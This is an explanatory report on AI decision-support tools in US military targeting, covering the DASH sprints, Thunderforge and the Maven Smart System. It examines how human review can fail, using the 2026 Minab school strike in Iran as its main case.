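At MASH, the output of one program became the input of the next. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added supporting forces. Different companies wrote the three programs, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that his team at first needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and a week later completed five or six in that time. Some of that improvement may have come from the week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that analysis of the data was still under way.

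Validity matters more when the tools form a chain. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Even at 97% each, about one plan in eleven contains a mistake. A battle manager who sees only the final plan may not notice that the first program got the target wrong.

In the next sprint, in July 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during play. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* says the sprint's data show that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. It gives no figures for speed or validity, so the 2025 results remain the main quantitative evidence.

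### Fifty hours to check one hour's output

Claude told reporters that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure that all the plans were viable. One vendor's program produced 6,000 options in an hour. If 70% of those were valid, the rate Henley gives for one vendor before the proposed fix, then 1,800 were bad. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 6,000 options would need 50 hours to check them all.

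Fifty officers would have to work without a break to keep up with that one program. One officer with one hour would have 0.6 seconds per option. Better software would not solve this, because even at 97% validity the officer would not know which 180 options were bad and would still need 50 hours to check them all. Thirty seconds per option is also optimistic for subtle errors. To catch the infrared weapon, a reviewer has to know what sensor it carries and look up the cloud cover over the target.

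The battle manager doesn't need to read all 6,000 options, only to find one good plan for each of 20 problems, and the software already ranks its suggestions. If 70% of the options are valid, an officer who starts at the top of each list and stops at the first valid one will check about 29 options in all. At 30 seconds each, that takes less than 15 minutes. Ohlund describes the aim similarly, as a menu of high-quality choices for the right commander.

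This is a good reply, but it leaves most of the choices to the software. If the officer sees the top three options for each problem, 60 out of 6,000 in total, no human looks at the other 99%. A human staff drops options too, but the commander can ask why. With software, the reason depends on how someone turned the commander's intent into scoring rules. If those rules give too little weight to the risk to civilians, the safer plans may all rank below third.

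A short list of three options also protects the officer less than it may seem to, because one error can affect all three. A program that ignores cloud will ignore it in every option, and may put three infrared weapons at the top. If errors were independent, the chance that all three options were bad would be under 3%, but shared errors make it higher.

Automatic checks are a better way to handle errors of that kind. A second program can reject any plan that runs an aircraft out of fuel or sends a heat-seeking weapon through cloud. If it caught 90% of the 1,800 bad options and rejected no good ones, 180 of the remaining 4,380 options would be bad, or about 4%. Three-option lists for the 20 problems would then contain two or three bad plans in total, instead of 18.

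The checks only catch mistakes that a programmer has foreseen, though, and they fail if they rely on the same faulty data as the planner. If a spreadsheet overstates a missile's range, both programs will accept an out-of-range shot. The remaining errors are rarer and more obscure, and the officer has to catch them after a long run of good plans, which encourages automation bias.

DASH 3 also gives reason to doubt how well officers would check these plans, because they resemble the crews whose own plans passed only 48% of the time. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, but someone who knows little about electronic warfare will struggle with both. The Air Force could measure how well crews check plans by adding some with known faults to the list and counting how many the crews reject. The operators at MASH did something similar when they looked for weaknesses in the software's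 logic, but they were evaluators with the programmers sitting behind them, which is easier than spotting a fault during a battle.

The terms for the human role are also shifting. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that a human in the loop helps to create the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations, sorts them and puts them in sequence, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". In the more common usage, the person in the second case is still in the loop, because nothing happens without their approval. Ohlund's distinction is arguably more informative because it separates officers who shape the options from officers who only pick one.

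### From single strikes to campaigns

A theatre staff planning a campaign has days or weeks, so the time needed to read a plan is less of an obstacle. But the plan is hard to check because it depends on what the enemy will do over months, which staff cannot verify against reference data such as missile ranges.

In 2024, US Army researchers presented COA-GPT, an early attempt to draft courses of action with a large language model, an AI system trained on text. It wrote plans for a battle in an adapted version of the video game StarCraft II, and a commander could ask for changes in ordinary language. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, uses COA-GPT to discuss how such systems might affect staff work. He accepts that they could speed up planning but fears that staffs will overvalue whatever the software can count. His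 main example is the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon under US defence secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units inflated the count, which was also a poor guide to the enemy's will to continue. He cites a later study in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

The warning applies to any program that picks plans by their score in a simulation. If the score counts destroyed tanks, the program will find plans that destroy tanks, whether or not losing tanks would make the enemy stop fighting. "Thirty times more options" has a similar problem, because the number of options is easy to count but only loosely connected with winning.

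Thunderforge brought language models to real theatre staffs. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, gave Scale AI a contract for a prototype, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the first users would be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) lists the intended uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and making strategic assessments. AI agents would simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action, according to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk.

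That arrangement lets the same system draft a plan and test it, so the test can repeat an error in the plan. If the model wrongly predicts that the enemy will not attack a certain port, its plan may land supplies there, and its simulated enemy will not attack the port. Human planners share blind spots too, so staffs often have a separate group play the enemy. A second model with different training, or a person playing the enemy, would make the test more independent.

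The Indo-Pacific Command planned to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* quotes a command official as saying that this was the command's first use of online AI tools for the purpose. Evidence of results comes mainly from the seller, Scale AI. An advertisement for an e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises a 36% cut in planning time and refers to Thunderforge's work at both commands. It does not state the baseline for that figure or whether the plans were any better.

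Even so, 36% is a more believable figure for a whole planning process than the huge ratios from DASH. Drafting courses of action is only one of the 13 battle-management decisions in the Air Force's model. If a crew spends three hours on a problem, including 19 minutes on drafting, software that drafts in one minute saves 18 minutes, or 10% of the total.

Another constraint is that staffs often cannot send secret documents to a commercial model over the internet. In a small Brazilian study of this problem, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) ran language models on a laptop with no connection and let them search an air force manual on identifying radars and other electronic targets. Four Brazilian Air Force image analysts took the same ten-question test as the models and could consult the manual. Three scored 10 and one scored 8, taking from 15 to 42 minutes. The main model scored 8 in 7.1 minutes.

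The abstract describes this as matching the human score, but it matches only the lowest of the four. The test also covered basic facts about radio waves and antennas, so it reveals little about planning. The most useful result is that the model lost its speed advantage over the fastest analyst when it had to explain its answers. It took 7.1 minutes to give bare answers, but 20.3 minutes when the researchers required a short justification for each one, which a reviewer would need in order to check it. It scored 8 both times, the same as the fastest analyst, who took 15 minutes. A smaller model fell from 7 correct answers to 5 when it had to explain them, although the researchers also changed a setting that makes answers more random.

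The main model was too large for the laptop's graphics card, so faster hardware would shorten those times. Newer models may well score higher. None of the four analysts used the model during the test. Dantas and colleagues next plan to have the same analysts write reconnaissance reports with it. The analysts rated the mental demand of that task at 6 out of 7 when they did it by hand.

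## Maven Smart System: one AI platform from field units to theatre headquarters

The Maven Smart System has supported thousands of real strikes, while the DASH programs have so far worked only in simulated battles. Maven is the US military's main AI software for targeting, and analysts in an army corps use the same platform as the staff of a theatre headquarters. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds it for the Pentagon. The platform grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that started in 2017 and also produces image-recognition models. Many people call both the platform and the project Maven.

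### From a satellite image to a rocket

According to the website OODA Loop, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested AI-assisted targeting at a base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. The soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a rocket launcher a message to fire, and the rocket destroyed the tank.

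The platform now draws on much more than satellite images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. These sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects, search the pictures and video, and the screen shows a yellow box around each object they find. A shared map combines these detections with the positions of friendly forces and civilians.

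A second view looks like the project boards that office teams use. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay that draws on product demonstrations and military training material, describes columns for the stages of targeting, with targets moving from left to right. The table follows an imaginary enemy rocket launcher through the process.

| Step | What the software does | What a human does |
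|---|---|---|
| Search | Brings the feeds together and runs detection models on them | Staff choose which models to run |
| Detect | Puts a yellow box around a suspected launcher | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Nominate | Opens a record in the first column of the board | An operator enters the detection with three clicks |
| Check | Shows friendly units and civilians nearby | Staff decide whether the target is lawful and how urgent it is |
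| Pair | Ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | An officer picks one |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| Fire | Sends the order to the unit | The crew fires |
| Assess | Shows new images and stores the damage report | An analyst judges whether the strike worked |

A human acts at every step, but only the analyst who confirms the label and the staff who check the target are responsible for identifying the object. If a hurried analyst accepts a yellow box around a lorry carrying pipes, everyone later in the process sees a record labelled "rocket launcher".

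The approval step depends on how the unit has set up the software. Artificial Bureaucracy reports that after the officer picks a weapon, the system either sends the package to someone else for approval or moves it straight to execution, depending on who is using it. A unit can therefore give two of the human decisions in the table to one person.

### What the language models added

Palantir connected large language models to the platform in late 2024, starting with Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon began to phase out Claude in 2026 after a dispute over permitted uses. According to CSIS, the tools let users ask questions about documents they upload, set up assistants that draw on their organisation's own information, and build small programs without writing code. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. A former technology chief of the programme said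 the models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

Writers disagree about how close the language models come to choosing targets. *Artificial Bureaucracy* says that they do not detect targets or match weapons to them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Both descriptions could be accurate. If a language model ranks 500 confirmed targets and the available aircraft can reach only the first 50, the model influences what gets hit even though it never examines an image.

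Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the language models were added and 5,000 with them, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven (GZERO Media, 2026). These figures come without an error rate. Errors in text are harder to spot than a misplaced yellow box, because an analyst can check the box by looking inside it but has to read the original documents to find what a summary left out. Officials say Maven processes about six million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people working eight hours a day.

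### From Somalia to NATO

Project Maven began with a narrower task, finding objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took on the user interface. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes the first field trials, in Somalia. The software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. After adjustments, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

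The 18th Airborne Corps turned the technology into a targeting system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the platform was central to the corps' targeting, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Developers worked in 90-day cycles, and the companies' engineers sat beside the soldiers. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the models were not adapted to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the Americans gathered new images and had companies retrain the models overnight.

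By May 2025 the platform had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it has since reached about 80,000, but this figure is extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. By March 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as space, was using Maven. That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a programme of record, which gives it stable funding, according to a memo seen by Bloomberg Government (*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

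NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version of Maven had reached full operational capability. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people have used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the rollout, told Forces News in *Melting the frozen middle* (2026) that senior leaders support it but many officers of his own rank would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". In October the US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. Previously only certain units had access, on a single secret network.

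### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven, reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), is that about 20 people in the corps' targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell handled targets that had to be hit quickly, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, said the smaller team had outperformed the 2003 cell, according to Breaking Defense.

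Much of the saving probably came from work that analysts no longer had to do. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. They copied detections by hand between eight or nine systems and sometimes walked between terminals to collect printouts. A personal website, heltaher, relays a targeting officer's estimate that one analyst could process 80 possible targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. If that is right, each analyst became less than three times as fast, which can explain only a small part of the hundredfold reduction in the cell's size.

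The ratio of 20 to 2,000 is also not a like-for-like comparison. The large cell served a real war across a whole theatre, while the small one took part in exercises. The 20 do not include the engineers who kept the software working, although at least 21 companies helped to develop it. Probasco does not define "performance", so it is unclear whether the small team chose targets as accurately or only as fast. The comparison is good evidence that a far smaller team can handle the flow of targets, but weak evidence for the exact factor of 100.

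As the software took over passing data, human approval took up a larger share of the total time. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that passing a target digitally took 743 minutes in 2020 and later less than one. If a commander needed an hour to decide in both cases, the decision would have taken 7% of the total time before and 98% afterwards. An hour is plausible because the corps said in 2021 that it had cut decision-making from as much as five hours to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

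Approval takes longer for more important targets. In Defense One's *CENTCOM Exercise Aims To Speed Up the Pace of War* (2023), Brigadier General John Cogbill said that getting a decision from the Joint Staff, the defense secretary or the president could take days or weeks. Staff might have to send a presentation with more than 100 top-secret photographs. These figures explain why the Army and Central Command turned their attention to the decision to fire, but they come from different settings, so they don't prove that it is always the slowest step.

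Central Command responded by giving everyone, from the analyst to the defense secretary, the same live page. A secretary looking at live data might notice that civilians have walked up to a target since an analyst found it, which a printed photograph would not show. The page also makes it easy for a secretary in Washington to take over decisions that a general used to make. Maven also gave the Army's artillery staffs direct access to satellite images that had been hard to get, so they can find distant targets themselves. The platform can move decisions up or down the chain of command, depending on who has the authority to approve them.

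Army leaders want the corps to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Artificial Bureaucracy calculates that 20 people sharing this work would each have 72 seconds per decision. That assumes only one person looks at each target. If an analyst, a lawyer and an officer each had to look, they would have an average of 24 seconds each. A single commander who had to approve all 1,000 decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each.

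### How often the detections are right

In 2024 Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The software did worse outside deserts. Those figures are out of date, because image recognition has improved quickly and developers have retrained the models many times. CSIS writes that the system's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no detection rate. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss how Maven performed in the war with Iran. No comparable newer figure appears to be public.

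Software that detected only 60% of targets could still be useful in 2024, because people could not look at most of the images. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Suppose 100 enemy vehicles are spread evenly over a set of images, and analysts correctly identify 84% of the vehicles they see. If they have time to view only a tenth of the images, they will find about eight vehicles. If the software scans every image first, it will detect 60, and the analysts will correctly confirm about 50 of those.

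The other 40 never reach an analyst, so human review cannot recover them. A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which can outnumber real detections when most vehicles in the images are harmless. Patriot crews faced a similar imbalance, with far more friendly aircraft than missiles. A staff officer needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to judge whether to trust a yellow box.

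Users have sometimes noticed when a model was failing. Soldiers in the corps saw performance drop as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve the model. Probasco also found that operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. Noticing failures this way is better protection than a confirmation click, but it requires operators to have some way to check what is actually there. During an exercise, they can drive out and see whether the target is a tank, but over enemy territory they often have only the feeds that Maven shows them.

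*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence that Maven's early use reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. During a 2019 raid in Syria, the software detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack that killed the friends and in which the labourer lost his right arm. US strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia also rose after the military began using Maven there, but Bureau of AI's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, notes that policy changes contributed. The rise therefore does not show how much of the harm the software caused.

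### The tempo of the Iran campaign

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. It hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school in Minab. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. By the third week the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures quoted by Al-Monitor. In 38 days the campaign hit more than 13,000 targets.

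The first day's total works out to one target every 86 seconds. CSIS says that total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure. The average over 38 days was about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes.

These rates do not measure how long anyone spent checking a target. Staff can prepare a strike on a fixed radar station months before a war, and several teams can work at once. For a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel, they may have only minutes. The White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. It sorted them by type, so the list does not show how many were on file before the war and how many Maven's users found during it.

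The campaign also ran well below the capacity that Manson reports for the software. If Maven can process 5,000 targets a day and US forces strike 500, then aircraft, munitions and the number of targets worth hitting must limit strikes more than processing does. US forces normally need 72 hours to plan a day's air sorties, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units which find targets faster will also run out of ammunition faster. Staff will dismiss some of the 5,000, so the spare capacity is smaller than it looks. Even so, commanders could probably take longer to check fixed targets without reducing the number of strikes, though a delay may mean losing a moving target.

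Some of the gains came outside targeting. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), a Washington Institute paper by a US Air Force officer, reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings to pilots from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning may make a pilot turn away for no reason, but that is usually much less harmful than a strike on the wrong building.

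### More time to judge, or more targets to approve

Supporters argue that Maven gives people back time to think. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools sift data so that leaders can "cut through the noise" and that humans will always decide what to shoot. An intelligence officer at the 2023 exercise said that when a piece of information contradicts the rest of the file, everybody can see where it came from and whom to ask. Under the old process, it might have sat in a different version of a slide.

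Critics doubt that people use the saved time in this way. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that prioritising speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification" (interview reposted by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline). Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears approval could become a formality. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from critics at a hearing in Washington.

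Much of the disagreement is about what armed forces do with the time they save. Suppose an analyst spends 97 minutes collecting data on a target and three minutes analysing it. If software cuts collection to seven minutes, the analyst can spend the other 90 on analysis, or keep the analysis at three minutes and handle ten targets in the time of one. The supporters' argument depends on something close to the first choice. Under the second, each target gets the same scrutiny as before, and there are ten times as many mistakes if the error rate stays the same.

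A commander with an efficient tool can ask for more checks or more strikes, and the Army's stated goals point towards more strikes. The corps' commander judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting, and the target of 1,000 decisions an hour measures volume. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, rejected the idea that the platform rushes commanders and called their speed a "consequence of the increased efficiency". That may be true, but it does not answer the critics, because commanders still choose how to use that efficiency.

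Some older evidence suggests that slower approval prevents mistakes. Artificial Bureaucracy recounts Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre that ran urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some shifts, under tighter rules than the Americans, and took longer to weigh the risks. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. The tighter rules may also have steered the British towards easier targets, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the extra time. But it describes officers who used that time to reconsider strikes and who held the operation back on several occasions.

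A shared platform also makes the separate approvals less independent. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Analysts could waste hours on conflicting records in those systems, but a conflict sometimes revealed an error. If three officers approve a strike from the same Maven record, they may all be relying on one analyst's click. Requiring a reviewer to consult a source outside the platform, at least for fixed targets near civilians, would restore some of that independence.

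### Who answers for the settings

Mosley told the BBC that responsibility for using Maven's output must remain with the military. Asked whether hurried commanders might have officers rubber-stamp that output, he said that Palantir's customers decide who gets to make what decision. The ownership terms broadly fit this answer. Palantir keeps the rights to its core platform, while the government owns the logic configured on top of it for Maven, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*.

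Many people set up the system. Companies and government agencies produce the detection models, and the unit's own soldiers can switch them off. Palantir writes the interface and the software that moves targets from one stage to the next. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, staff can redesign the sequence of steps to suit their commander, running some one after another and others in parallel. If the legal check runs alongside the choice of weapon, the aircraft may be ready to strike before the lawyer has finished, which would put pressure on the lawyer.

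More of this work is likely to shift to ordinary staff officers. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, reports that the Army is preparing an eight-hour course for operators and a separate course for people who want to build their own tools in Maven with little or no code. A captain could then build a tool that hides detections below a certain confidence, and a colonel who uses the tool the following year might not know about the filter.

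A commander has a legal duty to check a target and cannot hand that duty to Palantir or to the captain. But the commander can only answer sensibly for settings that someone has explained. The military already records who approved each strike. It could also record who changed a model, a filter or an approval route, and require a named officer to review those changes before the next operation. When the BBC asked who would be held responsible if something went wrong, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

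## The Minab school strike: why human review did not stop an error

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. US targeting records still listed the building as part of a naval base. Staff had reviewed the target several times before the launch, and an American analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed.

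### From naval compound to target list

The building once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. It was walled off from the base and became a school sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

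US analysts usually list potential targets years before a war, under several layers of oversight. A former senior defence official quoted by Reader Supported News said that once a building is in the database, nobody necessarily looks at it again until someone considers a strike.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times reported this in June 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises their account, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been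 connected to MIDB.

The Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed these alerts. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives their reason as "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

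Two chances to catch the error remained. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers normally look at a fixed target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for one. The second chance was target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. It is also unclear whether Central Command, which ran the operation, used it, though a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

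Central Command then created the coordinates from outdated information, according to initial findings reported by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. On the morning of the strike, news arrived that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff started telephoning parents to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. Many children were still waiting to be collected when the missiles hit. A teacher who survived said that the first hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

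### How many people died

Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. According to the news agency AP, Airwars estimates that as many as 168 people died, with between 95 and 111 injured.

Iranian state media reported 40 dead within hours, about 150 the next day and 168 soon afterwards. In April the county prosecutor revised the toll to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Some American reports give about 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180.

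The highest figure, 182, probably counts the adults twice. CNN, citing Iranian state media, reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, but until the April revision 168 was the Iranian figure for all the dead. The Airwars count is the best supported because it is based on names that its researchers matched to independent sources.

### Four accounts of the cause

Reporters have published several explanations, each based mainly on people who would not give their names.

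| Account | What went wrong | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| March, Albergotti | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Did not cause the error and might have caught it |
| June, Bloomberg, summarised by The Decoder | The 2019 note sat in an unlinked tool and nobody corrected the database | Better links and automatic checks might help in future |
| July, CNN, reported by Cohen | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old | Not given as a cause |
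| September, Bloomberg | Flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI | Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent data |

The September account describes the findings of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, says that people inside Central Command relied too much on the Maven Smart System. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, lists staff cuts among the same findings. Its headline overstates AI's role, since AI was one of several causes the investigators named.

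Most of these explanations are compatible, because a wrong entry leads to an error like this only if someone fails to correct it and someone later trusts it. The July and September accounts are harder to reconcile. If the software did warn commanders that the data were old, it is unclear why staff would have been mistaken to expect such warnings from Maven. The warnings may have covered the age of many records, while staff expected a specific alert that this building no longer looked like a naval facility. Or the commanders who dismissed the warnings may never have told the staff relying on Maven. Both explanations remain possible until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

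Reports also differ on how the school became a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site. Albergotti's sources say the site was a fixed target that had probably been on Central Command's list for years. Maven could have recommended a building from that list, in which case the software raised the building's priority but did not introduce the original error.

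The September account deserves more weight than the one from March because it draws on officials who took part in the inquiry. But everyone involved has a motive to shift the blame, commanders to the software and Palantir to the data.

### What the United States has confirmed

The US government has not accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was nearly finished and that the strike "correlated" with an American attack. President Donald Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us", though he later said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. The government has confirmed nothing about the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings or Maven's role.

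Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to CCTV's summary. Within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment also indicated US responsibility. The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation had replaced it. Another CNN source said both could have been done at the same time.

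The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted findings in April. Central Command kept them and let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have learned from it. The report remains unpublished. In October, Bloomberg reported that top officials intended to hold it until after the midterm elections, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.

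In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission was the first to reach a public conclusion. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind strikes on the school and on a sports facility, and that these were war crimes (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. For the school, the mission named the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026).

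The obvious defence is that US forces aimed at a specific building they believed was military. A mistaken belief can excuse an attacker who took all feasible precautions. CNN's July report is therefore more legally damaging than anything about AI, because a commander who knows a record needs checking, has time to check it and approves the strike anyway will struggle to argue that checking it was not feasible.

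### Three reviewers, one record

Having several people check a target protects civilians only if at least one of them looks at evidence that could show the others are wrong. Suppose each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of recognising a school from a current photograph. If they judge independently, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three see only an entry reading "naval facility" and an old picture that seems to match, they will nearly always approve the target, and so would a fourth reviewer who saw the same material.

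The same applies to software. If Maven displays the target database's contents on a map, an officer who compares the map with the database is comparing the record with itself. Their agreement looks like confirmation but adds no information. The crew of the Vincennes in 1988 had the correct altitude on a console in front of them, but in the Minab case a reviewer had to leave the target file and look in another system to find the correction.

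The age of the images complicates this explanation. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that they were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the coloured walls and the football pitch had been visible for at least a year. If the reported age is right, reviewers may have had a picture of the school and mistaken it for a base. Albergotti's sources call the changes subtle. A label can also affect what a reviewer sees, since someone who expects a naval compound may take a playing field for a place where sailors exercise. An independent reviewer would therefore need a newer image, and would need to see it before seeing the label.

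Speed makes such checks less likely, but the work involved is too small to excuse leaving them out. If comparing a new image of a target with an old one takes half an hour, checking the first day's 1,000 or so targets would take about 500 hours. About 21 analysts could do that in two days of 12-hour shifts. Most of the work could also have been done before the last two days, because the school had stood there for roughly ten years.

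Finding 21 people with the right skills may be hard. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such posts in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

In the Minab case, the analyst had a doubt in 2019, and the software's alerts gave a more general reason for doubt before the war, both early enough to act on. Haste probably mattered most at the time of the alerts, when commanders had to choose between re-checking old records and having a full target list ready for the first day.

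### Whether it could have happened without AI

The database error could have happened without AI, and an officer using an outdated paper file could have approved the same building. The building had become a school by 2016, a year before Project Maven began. According to The Decoder, US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably have prevented the deaths. An internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for running such a search on every target. But his sources say the computer-vision comparison was usually run only after a person had noticed something odd. Software that can scan thousands of images was therefore used only on the few targets someone already doubted, when it would have been more useful on the rest.

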